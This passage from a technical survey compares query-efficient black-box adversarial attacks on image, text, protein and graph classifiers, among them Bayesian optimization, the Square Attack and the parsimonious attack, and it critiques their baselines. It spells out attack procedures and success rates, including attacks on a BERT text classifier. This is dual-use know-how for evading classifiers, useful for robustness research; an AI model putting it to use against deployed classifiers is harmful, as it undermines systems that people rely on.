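| Bandit attack | 56.59%, 44, 20 | 66.44%, 40, 16 | 62.10%, 45, 20 |
| NES | 15.20%, 152, 200 | 20.27%, 152, 200 | 16.41%, 152, 200 |

The advantage in success rate is clear only on Inception-v3, since the next-best attack is within two percentage points on the other two networks. NES looks especially weak because it sends queries in batches of 100, so it can take only two steps. The striking difference is in the median, which is 6.

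The attack starts with five random points and fits its surrogate model to them. The printed algorithm doesn't check these five for success, so the lowest query count it can report is 6. A median of 6 then means that the attack succeeded at the first query the surrogate model chose for at least 37% of all the ResNet-50 images, 41% of the Inception-v3 images and 31% of the VGG16 images. If the actual program did count successes among the random points, the surrogate model contributed even less to these results.

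Five observations provide very little information about 972 values. If the margin is nearly linear, the best of five random patterns of +ε and −ε tiles gains on average 1.2 times the typical effect of one such pattern. An ideal combination of the five, weighted by their margins, would gain about 1.5 times that effect, while the best pattern on the whole grid would gain about 25 times. So even with a perfect linear fit, the sixth query could improve only slightly on the best of the first five.

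The random starting points may be a simpler explanation for many of the early successes. Shukla and colleagues draw each value from a standard normal distribution, then clip the enlarged perturbation to ±0.05. About 96% of the values lie outside that range, so the first five queries are almost exactly random tile patterns at full strength. Meunier and colleagues found that a single pattern of this kind fools ImageNet classifiers on many images. If one of the five had succeeded, an uninformed model would propose a point close to it. Most tiles would still be clipped to the same limit, so the sixth image would be almost identical to one the classifier had already misclassified.

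The surrogate model had more data in the remaining successes, which came after the sixth query. Given the means and medians, these took an average of at least 28 queries on ResNet-50, 20 on Inception-v3 and 38 on VGG16, so the surrogate may have been useful by then. But Shukla and colleagues report that several other acquisition functions, including the predicted margin alone, worked equally well. The uncertainty estimate, which distinguishes a Gaussian process from simpler models, therefore doesn't seem to have mattered. They didn't test random tile patterns, or a random search that keeps improvements, on the same grid.

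Bayesian optimization stayed ahead of the bandit attack on ResNet-50 and VGG16 between 200 and 1,000 queries. Above 1,000, both the parsimonious and bandit attacks did better. A coarse grid may contain no adversarial perturbation for the remaining images, and a model with short length scales gains little from additional queries.

### What newer methods have changed

The main advance since 2020 is a simple change by Hvarfner and colleagues, who let the expected length scale grow with √D, as the distance between random points does. At the most likely length scale under their prior, about 0.2√D, the correlation between two typical random points is about 0.14, regardless of the number of values. The model can then make inferences about distant points, and fitting can still shorten the length scale of any value that turns out to be important.

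With this change, an otherwise standard method worked on problems with up to 6,392 values, using about 1,000 queries. CMA-ES never outperformed it on five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 values, though none of these was an attack on a classifier. The result still suggests a different reading of the attacks of 2019 and 2020. According to Hvarfner and colleagues, the usual software favored short length scales, including BoTorch, which Shukla and colleagues used. The additive model may have helped Ru and colleagues mainly by making distances smaller, which a better prior would also have done.

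Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, went further and replaced the flexible Gaussian process with a linear model. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, the linear model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 input values. They argue that when there are only about as many queries as input values, the data can't support a more complicated model.

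Fitting a linear model exactly to n queries of D values each takes time proportional to nD², compared with n³ for the ordinary method. With 972 values, this is about 100 times faster at 10,000 queries, but the ordinary method is faster at 200.

The sphere is meant to correct a tendency that might help an attacker. Doumont and colleagues proved that a plain linear model with a standard acquisition function always queries the boundary of the allowed box, and on two of their test problems it queried only corners. This ruins the search when good solutions lie inside the box. Under an L∞ limit, however, a nearly linear margin is highest at the corners, so the uncorrected model might do better in attacks than it did on their problems.

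Some of the more complicated techniques now look unnecessary. Many methods confine the search to a trust region, a box around the best point that grows after successes and shrinks after failures. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, found that adding a trust region to the method of Hvarfner and colleagues brought no improvement on six benchmark problems. They also avoided the cubic growth in fitting time by fitting the model to only the latest 100 observations, which keeps the time per fit constant and removes one obstacle to attacks that make many queries. With 20 queries chosen at a time, this version was competitive with a much more complicated method over about 20,000 evaluations.

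They warn that recent papers often compare new methods with faulty or outdated versions of the standard one. Reported speedups can therefore reflect a weak baseline.

Researchers have also tested newer methods directly on classifiers. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, report an average 5.4-fold speedup over other methods in attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their method uses the fact that a Gaussian process for a function also gives a normal distribution for its gradient. It first spends some queries reducing the uncertainty of the gradient at the current point. Then it chooses a direction v in which to reduce the loss and takes a step. If the slope along v has mean μ_v and standard deviation σ_v, the score of that direction is the expected decrease, given that the loss does decrease:

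P(v) = σ_v · φ(γ)/Φ(−γ) − μ_v, where γ = μ_v/σ_v.

An earlier method chose the direction most likely to reduce the loss, which can favor likely but tiny improvements. Slopes of −2 ± 1 and −0.2 ± 0.1 both have a 97.7% chance of being negative, but the new score is ten times higher for the first. However, the new score ignores what happens when the loss rises. A slope of 0 ± 3 scores 2.4, more than the 2.1 for −2 ± 1, although it is equally likely to raise or lower the loss. Reducing the uncertainty first makes such choices less common.

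This brings Bayesian optimization close to NES, except that NES discards its queries after each gradient estimate, while the Gaussian process can reuse them.

The largest saving comes from outside information. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, replace the constant m with the loss of a substitute network, f′(x):

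μ(x) = f′(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − y′),

where y now contains the observed losses and y′ the substitute network's losses at the same points. The Gaussian process only has to model the difference between the two networks. Before any queries its uncertainty is the same everywhere, so the first query is simply the best white-box attack on the substitute network. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on every image with an average of fewer than 20 queries.

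A poor substitute network can do harm. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total shortfall from the best possible loss that is proportional to the size of f − f′ in a norm defined by the kernel. If the two functions are unrelated but equally large, their difference is √2 times as large as f, so the bound is 41% worse than with no substitute network. The attack therefore scales f′ by a factor λ and adjusts λ as results come in, so that it can largely ignore a useless network. These query counts are not comparable with those of GenAttack or the additive model, because those methods start with no knowledge of any similar classifier.

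## Bayesian optimization with labels only or discrete inputs

A classifier that returns only labels gives a Gaussian process the same answer for every failed query. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes*, ran Bayesian optimization against such classifiers anyway. Within 1,000 queries, their attack fooled ResNet-50 on 67.48% of images, compared with 10.31% for Sign-OPT, an established label-only attack. But the surrogate model had nothing to learn from the answers, so most of this success probably came from the search space. (The results here are from the 2021 version, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, which also contains the decoder comparison described earlier.)

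### An objective with only two values

The attack keeps the Gaussian process and expected improvement of the 2019 score-based version but replaces the margin with

f(z) = −1 if the label stays the same, and 0 if it changes.

The attack stops at the first 0, so before success every observation is −1. Fitting the model then sets m, the value expected before any queries, to −1. The data term in the marginal likelihood, −½ yᵀK⁻¹y, can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when m matches the observations. The list y now contains only zeros, so the prediction μ(z) is −1 everywhere, the same as the best value so far. Expected improvement reduces to

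EI(z) = σ(z) · φ(0) ≈ 0.40 · σ(z).

The attack therefore queries where the model is most uncertain, away from points it has already tried. The upper confidence bound, −1 + βσ, leads to the same choice.

In the earlier example with queries at z = 0 and z = 1, expected improvement favored z = 1.5, close to the better result. If both queries return −1 instead, the uncertainties don't change, but expected improvement becomes 0.21 at z = 1.5 and 0.38 at z = 2.5, so the attack chooses the more distant point.

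Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the observed values are identical "in the initial search phase", but reply that the Gaussian process still tracks uncertainty, so the attack won't query a point close to earlier ones. However, the values stay identical until the attack succeeds. Until then, the uncertainty and the fitted length scales depend only on where the queries were. With the same starting points and random seed, the attack would propose the same perturbations in the same order for every image and classifier. An attacker could compute the list once and reuse it without a surrogate model.

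With hundreds of values and short length scales, the uncertainty is almost the same everywhere, so the attack is close to a series of independent random draws.

Shukla and colleagues don't report a control that draws random perturbations from the same subspace. The closest evidence is their remark that other acquisition functions worked equally well, as in the 2019 attack. When all the answers are −1, two of those functions, the predicted value alone and the probability of improvement, are each constant across untried points. If they worked as well as expected improvement, choosing points by uncertainty probably didn't help.

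### Results within 1,000 queries

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ limit of 0.05, followed by the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 67.48%, 46 | 44.29%, 72 | 78.47%, 34 |
| Sign-OPT | 10.31%, 660 | 7.51%, 706 | 15.85%, 667 |
| Opt-attack | 5.73%, 246 | 2.87%, 332 | 7.53%, 251 |

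The average on ResNet-50 is only 46 queries, out of a budget of 1,000. If random patterns were equally likely to work on every image, a 67% success rate would imply an average of about 400. Many patterns must therefore work on some images and almost none on others.

The two baselines make little progress in the first 1,000 queries because they search over every pixel and use queries to measure and reduce the distance to the decision boundary. According to Shukla and colleagues, existing attacks can come close to the Bayesian attack's success rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed about five times as many queries as the Bayesian attack to match its success rate.

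The 2019 score-based attack fooled Inception-v3 on at least 41% of images by its sixth query, while the label-only attack reached only 44.29% after 1,000 queries. If both attacks had sent random tile patterns at full strength, 1,000 patterns should have worked on far more images than six patterns did. The experiments may have differed in another setting, such as the grid or the bounds of the search, or the scores may have helped the 2019 attack more than expected from only five observations.

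The label-only attack can also target a specific class. On CIFAR-10, with a looser L∞ limit of 0.1, it made the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class for 48.93% of images, compared with 3.50% for Sign-OPT.

### Separating the subspace from the optimizer

For L2 limits, Shukla and colleagues searched over low-frequency Fourier coefficients. They also ran Sign-OPT in a low-frequency Fourier subspace, which helps separate the effect of the search space from that of the optimizer. The success rates below are for 1,000 queries and an L2 limit of 20.

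| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, all pixels | 43.51% | 22.78% | 60.63% |
| Sign-OPT, Fourier subspace | 55.97% | 34.79% | 70.81% |
| Bayesian optimization, Fourier subspace | 66.67% | 39.92% | 71.99% |

On VGG16, the subspace adds about 10 percentage points to Sign-OPT's success rate, and switching to Bayesian optimization adds only 1.2 more, which is less than the sampling error for 1,000 images. On ResNet-50, the subspace adds 12.5 points and switching to Bayesian optimization adds another 10.7.

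Another test on ResNet-50 kept Bayesian optimization but changed the subspace. Replacing the Fourier vectors with random ones cut the success rate from 66.67% to 33.33%, below that of Sign-OPT on all pixels. Using only cosines or only sines made little difference, with success rates of 64.38% and 63.74%. Changing the subspace therefore had about three times the effect of changing the optimizer.

An L2 limit of 20 is four times the limit used to evaluate the Square Attack. At a limit of 5 on ResNet-50, searching the Fourier subspace instead of all pixels raised Sign-OPT's success rate only from 13.74% to 13.99%, while the Bayesian attack reached 20.1%.

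Shukla and colleagues credit Bayesian optimization with the remaining advantage, particularly the lower query counts. But Sign-OPT uses its queries to measure the distance to the boundary repeatedly, while the Bayesian attack tries a new perturbation with each query and stops at the first success. An attack that drew perturbations at random would have that advantage too. The query counts are also hard to compare. Sign-OPT in the Fourier subspace averages 919 queries at a limit of 5 and 903 at a limit of 20, although a looser limit should take far fewer queries to reach. These averages are probably not the number of queries it needed to first come within the limit.

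### Giving the surrogate something to learn

A label-only attack can obtain graded information by spending several queries on each candidate. Ilyas and colleagues did this by testing noisy copies of an image. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, the paper that introduced Opt-attack, used the distance to the decision boundary instead. Zhang and Yu (2021), in *BO-DBA*, combined this distance with Bayesian optimization, arguing that a Gaussian process can't build an accurate model when every answer is −1. They turn z into a direction θ of length 1 and minimize

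g(z) = the smallest distance λ > 0 at which x + λθ changes the label.

To measure g, the attack moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then locates the boundary more precisely by binary search. This gives every direction its own value, so the surrogate model can compare candidates that are still too far from the original image. The drawback is that each measurement takes multiple queries. If each took ten, a budget of 300 would give the model only 30 observations.

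Zhang and Yu tested the attack with 300 queries, counting a success if no value changed by more than 16/255. With three parameters of a procedural noise pattern, it succeeded on 84% of images, close to the 89% of the score-based attack by Co and colleagues. With a grid of 48 values, it succeeded on only 29%, compared with 51% for the score-based attack by Ru and colleagues. Zhang and Yu attribute the 29% rate to having too few observations for 48 values.

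The patterns may also explain much of the gap. In a separate test, Perlin noise without optimization caused errors on 26.9% of images, and patterns from bilinear enlargement on 4.7%. With optimization, the success rates were 87% and 27%. Zhang and Yu didn't try random parameters with the same number of queries, so the surrogate's contribution is unknown here too.

Other label-only attacks get more information from outside the queries. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) use a substitute network to guide the search. They report about five times the success rate of the attacks used for comparison, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

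### A kernel for words and proteins

Discrete inputs present a different difficulty. The classifier may return scores, but the Matérn kernel needs distances between inputs, and the words in a sentence have no natural positions on a scale. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use a kernel that checks which positions differ:

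k(w, w′) = s² · exp(−Σ 1/βᵢ), summing over the positions i where w and w′ have different words.

The attack learns a length scale βᵢ for each word position. Suppose βᵢ is 0.5 for the position of "terrible" and 10 for that of "restaurant". Two reviews that differ only in the word at the "terrible" position have a correlation of 0.14, while two that differ only at the "restaurant" position have a correlation of 0.90. The model learns which positions affect the score, but it treats all replacements for a word as equally different from one another.

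Correlations still shrink as more words change. When each 1/βᵢ is 0.5, its average under the attack's prior, the correlation is 0.61 between texts that differ in one word and 0.007 between texts that differ in ten. The attack limits this problem by working on blocks of up to 40 words and considering only texts that differ in one word from the best one so far. It sends four queries at a time, chosen to have high expected improvement and to differ from one another. After it succeeds, it uses more queries to reduce the number of changed words.

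Lee and colleagues compared it mainly with greedy attacks and particle swarm optimization, using the same possible replacements for each comparison. Greedy attacks rank the words by importance and replace them in that order, changing each word at most once. Particle swarm optimization keeps a population of candidate solutions and moves them toward the best ones found so far. The table gives results on BERT, a language model trained here to classify text, with the average number of queries over all attacked texts.

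| Texts and competing attack | Competing attack | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| News, PWWS (greedy) | 57.1%, 367 | 77.4%, 217 |
| News, TextFooler (greedy) | 84.7%, 346 | 96.0%, 154 |
| News, particle swarm | 67.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 5,176 |
| Short movie reviews, particle swarm | 90.9%, 6,299 | 90.9%, 403 |
| Long movie reviews, particle swarm | 100%, 113,343 | 100%, 352 |

Bayesian optimization found adversarial examples that the greedy attacks missed. In the first comparison, the greedy attack PWWS fooled the classifier on 267 texts. Bayesian optimization succeeded on 262 of those and on another 101. Because Bayesian optimization can revise earlier replacements, it searches many more combinations than a greedy attack.

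Compared with particle swarm optimization, Bayesian optimization mostly saved queries. The two attacks had identical success rates in six of nine comparisons, perhaps because no permitted replacements could fool the classifier on the remaining texts. But Lee and colleagues didn't test a genetic algorithm or a random search that changes one word at a time and keeps improvements, so their results don't show how much of the saving came from the surrogate model and how much from making small changes to the best text.

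The method also worked on a protein classifier, with success rates of 99.8% to 100%, compared with 83.8% to 89.6% for TextFooler. Some of its successes on text may not be adversarial examples. In one review, the attack replaced "best" with "allright", which arguably changes the reviewer's opinion.

### Graphs, with random search as a control

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) tested the surrogate more directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the attack mainly adds or removes edges. The attack describes each graph with Weisfeiler-Lehman features, which count the nodes with each combination of node type and neighboring types. For example, in a row of three identical nodes, the two end nodes have one neighbor each and the middle node has two. Joining the end nodes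 makes a triangle, where every node has two neighbors, so the counts change from (2, 1) to (0, 3).

The surrogate predicts the margin as a weighted sum of these counts, using Bayesian linear regression. This is a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(G, G′) = Σⱼ φⱼ(G) · φⱼ(G′) / λⱼ,

where φⱼ(G) is the count of feature j in graph G. A large λⱼ pushes that feature's weight toward zero. In tests with 25 to 100 observed graphs, the linear model usually predicted about as well as a more flexible Gaussian process, and its fitting time grows only linearly with the number of queries.

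The attack changes one edge per stage. It uses about 40 queries to choose the edge, keeps the best change, and can reverse it later. A genetic algorithm searches for the graph with the highest expected improvement, which takes no queries because it evaluates only the surrogate.

The table shows the percentage of graphs that a graph convolutional network (GCN) and Graph U-Net still labeled correctly. IMDB-M contains networks of actors, and COLLAB contains networks of researchers.

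| Attack | GCN, IMDB-M | GCN, PROTEINS | GCN, COLLAB | Graph U-Net, PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Random, many edges at once | 47.4 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| Genetic algorithm, many edges at once | 47.8 | 14.9 | 58.6 | 75.0 |
| Random, one edge at a time | 46.2 | 10.1 | 49.8 | 66.6 |
| Bayesian optimization, one edge at a time | 45.2 | 10.8 | 35.4 | 58.8 |

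Bayesian optimization beat the genetic algorithm in every column, but so did random search once it changed one edge at a time, so beating the genetic algorithm is little evidence that a surrogate helps. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, random search with one-edge changes and Bayesian optimization. They are nearly equal for the GCN on IMDB-M and PROTEINS, but Bayesian optimization is clearly ahead for Graph U-Net on PROTEINS. Its lead is largest on COLLAB, though results there varied considerably across the three trials.

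The near tie on PROTEINS is partly due to a generous limit on changes. For a graph of average size, with 39 nodes and 73 edges, the attack could make about 45 changes. When Wan and colleagues reduced the limit to a tenth of that, the GCN classified 26.4% of graphs correctly after Bayesian optimization and 32.1% after one-at-a-time random search. At a thirtieth of the original limit, which allows only one or two changes to an average graph, the figures were 52.6% and 60.5%.

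The surrogate also saved queries. On graphs built from MNIST digits, Bayesian optimization and random search both eventually fooled the classifier every time, but Bayesian optimization did so about twice as fast. It changed an average of 1.84 edge connections per graph, compared with 2.54 for random search.

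## Whether the optimizer or the search space saves the queries

Wan and colleagues gave random search and Bayesian optimization the same set of one-edge changes to a graph, so the difference in results measures what the surrogate model added. Attacks on images need the same kind of test. Researchers have to change only the optimizer to measure its contribution, and only the search space to measure the contribution of the search space, while keeping the classifier, images, size limit, query budget and objective the same.

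Most papers compare complete attacks, each with its own encoding. Exceptions that compare optimizers on the same encoding include Meunier and colleagues, who tested evolution strategies on tiles, as well as Qiu and colleagues, Roith and colleagues, and Zarzecki and Arabas. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) includes one experiment that comes close to this. Fewer papers keep the optimizer fixed and vary the search space, and the best example is an ablation of the Square Attack.

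The Square Attack and the parsimonious attack show how much an attack can achieve without a population or a surrogate model.

### The parsimonious attack

This attack, by Moon and colleagues, sets every value of the perturbation to +ε or −ε. When they ran projected gradient descent to convergence on CIFAR-10, it also left most values at one of these two limits. The parsimonious attack looks for a good corner as follows:

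1. Divide each color channel into blocks 32 pixels wide and set every block to −ε.
2. Take a batch of 64 blocks. For each one, query the classifier with only that block switched to +ε, and record the gain in the objective.
3. Switch the block with the largest gain, then the next, for as long as the gains stay positive.
4. Switch back any block that now does better at −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other batches.
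6. Split every block into four and start again from the current perturbation.

Remeasuring every gain after each switch would take too many queries, so the attack ranks the blocks by their last measured gain and rechecks only the top one. If its new gain still exceeds the second block's old gain, the attack switches it. Otherwise the block goes back into the ranking with its new gain. This always finds the best block if gains can only shrink as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity.

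A classifier's loss may not have that property. Moon and colleagues give an example with two values, where switching the second gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first has been switched. The loss is nearly flat while the classifier is confident, so early changes look less useful than they are. The method still works reasonably well if such violations are mild.

For Inception-v3, the attack builds a 256 × 256 perturbation and enlarges it, so the first pass has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. If half of the blocks in a batch are switched, the batch takes 64 queries for the first gains, about 32 for rechecks and about 32 for step 4, or roughly 130 in total. The whole first pass then takes nearly 400 queries. The median untargeted attack needed 237, so it probably succeeded while the blocks were still at their largest size.

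Within 10,000 queries, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 98.5% of images, about four percentage points more than the bandit attack and far more than NES. On the images where NES succeeded, the attack averaged 376 queries, compared with 603 for the bandit attack and 1,660 for NES. At a stricter limit, ε = 0.01, its lead over the bandit attack grew to about nine percentage points. In targeted attacks, it needed a median of 5,373 queries, compared with 12,650 for NES. But NES searched every pixel separately, so these results don't distinguish the benefit of the greedy search from that of the blocks.

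### The Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues dropped the fixed grid and the measured gains. Their L∞ attack keeps one perturbation and changes it at random:

1. Start with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe is randomly +ε or −ε in each color channel.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each channel, set all its pixels to +ε or all to −ε, again at random.
3. Query the classifier and keep the change if it lowers the loss.
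4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search proceeds.

The first squares each cover 5% of the image. The area of new squares halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and then after every 2,000. In a 224-pixel-wide image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Later squares can overlap earlier ones and undo their effects.

On Inception-v3, the untargeted Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average of 197 queries, compared with 630 for CMA-ES on tiles and 722 for the parsimonious attack. All three targeted attacks succeeded on every image, but the Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for CMA-ES and 7,184 for the parsimonious attack. The figures for the other two attacks come from earlier papers, so the images probably differed.

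The median number of queries on VGG-16 is one, so at least half of the attacks succeeded with the starting stripes alone. The targeted result is therefore better evidence that the search itself helps.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, with fewer than 200 queries, their attack's success rate is about 20 percentage points higher than that of the Bayesian attack by Shukla and colleagues on all three networks. This can't be right for Inception-v3 at 200 queries, because the Bayesian attack's published success rate is 81.6%, and a 20-point lead would exceed 100%. The reported lead may refer to smaller query budgets or to an earlier set of results.

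The attack is less dominant under an L2 limit, where it has to shrink one part of the perturbation to enlarge another. In targeted L2 attacks, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

### Why squares help

Andriushchenko and colleagues give two reasons for using squares. The first is that each convolutional filter processes small windows of the image, and a change can affect the filter's output most when it covers a whole window. For a given number of changed pixels, a square covers the most whole windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 windows, a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10, and a line covers none.

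This argument favors compact shapes, but it gives little reason to prefer large squares in particular. With a 7 × 7 filter, a 50 × 50 square covers 1,936 windows and a 25 × 100 rectangle covers 1,786, only 8% fewer. The argument also concerns the largest possible effect on the first layer, which may not help to change the label.

The second reason, which explains why tiling helps, is that neighboring gradient values tend to be similar. Changing a whole square in one direction therefore usually moves the margin further than giving each pixel its own random sign.

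The ablation on ResNet-50 tests these ideas by keeping random search and changing the steps. Every version succeeded on all the images.

| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
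| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Using squares with a single sign per channel reduces the average number of queries by a factor of 5.5. Squares help even when every pixel has an independent sign. The gradient argument does not predict this, because in a linear model changing such a square has no more effect on average than changing scattered pixels. The filter argument might explain this part of the saving, or some squares may land on regions where the classifier is especially sensitive.

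The search space hardly changes between these versions. Scattered changes can reach any corner of the L∞ box, and small squares can reach most of the same patterns. The versions differ mainly in which patterns the attack tries first. An attack can therefore use knowledge about images in its steps as well as in its encoding, and neither requires a population or a surrogate model.

### Changing the optimizer

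In tests by Qiu and colleagues, CMA-ES had a large lead over NES and a (1+1) strategy, but the lead nearly disappeared in easier attacks. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.09, all three succeeded on more than 95% of images. Their NES was also a weak baseline, with a population of one and a success rate of 89.8% at ε = 0.05. In the tiled attacks by Roith and colleagues, NES used 50 samples per step and reached 99.8%, so much of CMA-ES's lead may be due to how NES was configured.

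Roith and colleagues ran the broadest fixed-space test, with consensus-based optimization (CBO) as the main competitor to NES. CBO keeps 50 candidates and computes a weighted average c, in which candidates with a lower loss count for more. It then moves each candidate xₙ toward that average and adds noise:

xₙ ← xₙ − τλ(xₙ − c) + √τ · σ · (xₙ − c) · ξ.

Here τ is the step size, λ sets the strength of the pull, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ξ is a list of random numbers, one for each value. The noise shrinks as the candidates converge, as in differential evolution. CBO queries only 10 of the 50 candidates per step.

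The table gives success rates and average query counts over all runs, including failures. The targeted ImageNet attack had a budget of 100,000 queries and the others 10,000.

| Search space and classifier | NES | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, targeted, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 1,823 | 100%, 494 |
| Tiles, untargeted, ResNet-50 | 99.8%, 1,054 | 99.9%, 259 |
| Tiles, targeted, Inception-v3 | 98.3%, 10,452 | 96.5%, 16,185 |
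| 50 movable squares, untargeted, ResNet-50 | 82.8%, 3,946 | 90.5%, 1,214 |
| Low-frequency cosines, L2 limit, untargeted, ResNet-50 | 91.8%, 3,320 | 33.7%, 6,947 |
| One pixel, untargeted, VGG-16 | 3.1%, 9,782 | 11.0%, 9,038 |

No optimizer is best in every search space. For untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50, the optimizer and the search space matter about equally. Replacing NES with CBO cuts the number of queries by a factor of three to four, and replacing the movable squares with tiles cuts it by a similar factor (almost five for CBO).

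Some of these gaps come from settings rather than the general approach. NES probed each value with noise of 0.001, which moves a pixel or square by only about 0.2 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image. Most position probes therefore had no effect, so NES had no slope to follow. On tiled VGG-16 attacks, CBO's median was 10 queries, or one batch, so many of its successes probably came from random starting points.

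Roith and colleagues also tested consensus hopping, a variant in which all candidates jump to their weighted average and spread out again with fixed noise. They proved that, with many samples and small steps, it approximates the same gradient step as NES. In the CIFAR-10 test, it averaged 1,833 queries, almost exactly as many as NES.

They then gave CBO the Square Attack's random squares as its noise, let it search the full image, and reduced the population to 10. Every attack on ResNet-50 succeeded. The square steps brought a large improvement, cutting the average from 259 queries for CBO on tiles to 96. The original Square Attack averaged 73 queries with one candidate, so the population brought no visible advantage.

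Ughi and colleagues compared GenAttack, the parsimonious attack, the Square Attack and two others, including their own BOBYQA-based attack, in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. The BOBYQA attack fits a linear model to recent results for a batch of blocks and moves to the best predicted point nearby. Each attack kept its own encoding. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, the Square Attack fooled the classifier on 97% of attempts within 1,000 queries, the parsimonious attack on 94% and the BOBYQA attack on 88%. GenAttack had the lowest success rate in almost every setting.

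Their last experiment came closer to a fixed-space test. They let the three best attacks change only the 1,000 pixels with the highest local variance in each CIFAR-10 image, without using blocks. The Square Attack lost its lead, performing almost the same as the parsimonious attack at high limits and worse at ε = 0.05. The BOBYQA attack did best at the smallest limits, where a linear model is more accurate. On ImageNet, none of the three succeeded within 15,000 queries under this restriction.

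The ranking also depended on how the classifier was trained. On an ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial examples, the parsimonious attack reached 33% at ε = 0.1, the BOBYQA attack 24% and the Square Attack 7%.

### Do many local optima favor populations?

A population might help if the objective has many local optima, points that no small change improves. In August 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas tested for these with a greedy search. The search raises randomly chosen values of the perturbation, keeping each change that doesn't make the objective worse, until the label changes. It then reduces each changed value as far as it can without restoring the correct label. Runs with different random seeds ended at different perturbations, often of different quality, so Zarzecki and Arabas concluded that the problem has many local optima.

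That conclusion is plausible for a neural network, but the experiment would give the same result without separate local optima. Suppose a linear classifier, whose margin has no separate local optima, changes its label once δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1. One run might end at (1, 0), another at (0, 1) and a third at (0.5, 0.5). The final step can't reduce either value on its own without undoing the label change, so the runs stay there. A better test would continue each run until no small change improved the objective, then check whether a barrier separated the end points.

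Even with many local optima, a population helps only if other searches get stuck at ones where the label stays correct. The Square Attack keeps only one candidate and rarely fails on standard ImageNet networks under the usual L∞ limit. The one-pixel attack is a more promising case for populations. In a test on VGG-16 by Roith and colleagues, differential evolution succeeded on 11.1% of images and a Cauchy (1+1) strategy on 4.8%. But the (1+1) strategy's successes took an average of only 30 of the 10,000 allowed queries. It probably got stuck early in the other runs, so restarting it might have closed much of the gap.

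Zarzecki and Arabas also compared seven optimizers that could change every pixel: a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two other population methods. The ranking depended on α, the weight of a penalty for large perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 24.7% of images with no penalty and on 81.8% with α = 1. Grey Wolf Optimizer's success rate rose from 1.3% to 64.9%.

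A penalty on size shouldn't make it easier to change the label, so the runs without one may have had a fault. Almost all of their successes came in the first generation of 500 random perturbations. The success rates are multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests that the tests used only 77 and 20 images. The tests had no random-search baseline, so we can't tell from them whether a population helps.

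### Flawed baselines and current standings

Errors in baselines can be as large as the differences between optimizers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code for the bandit attack chose its test images without standardizing them as the network expected. Correcting this reduced the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 from 8.4% to 2.0%. Roith and colleagues reran SimBA-DCT on Inception-v3 and got a success rate of 86.9%, compared with the published 97.8%, possibly because the images differed. The strongest baseline may also come from another category. In tests by Suya and colleagues, a label-only attack usually beat both attacks built for partial scores.

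The Square Attack, which led the random-search methods in BlackboxBench, remains the usual baseline for attacks that use no outside information. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares it with the paper's own attack, RIBA.

RIBA trains a surrogate model, a neural network with only six hidden units, to predict the margin from past queries. It uses the predictions to adjust the Gaussian distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99.2% of images for every network. The table gives the average and median numbers of queries.

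| Classifier | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147, 67 | 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 221, 31 | 239, 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 204, 102 | 311, 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA searches all 3,072 values separately and still needs fewer queries than the Square Attack. This is some of the best evidence that a surrogate model can make up for the lack of squares or tiles, but Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on that same classifier and left the Square Attack at its suggested settings. RIBA also did better on the hardest 5% of Inception-v3 images, averaging 2,069 queries compared with the Square Attack's 2,779.

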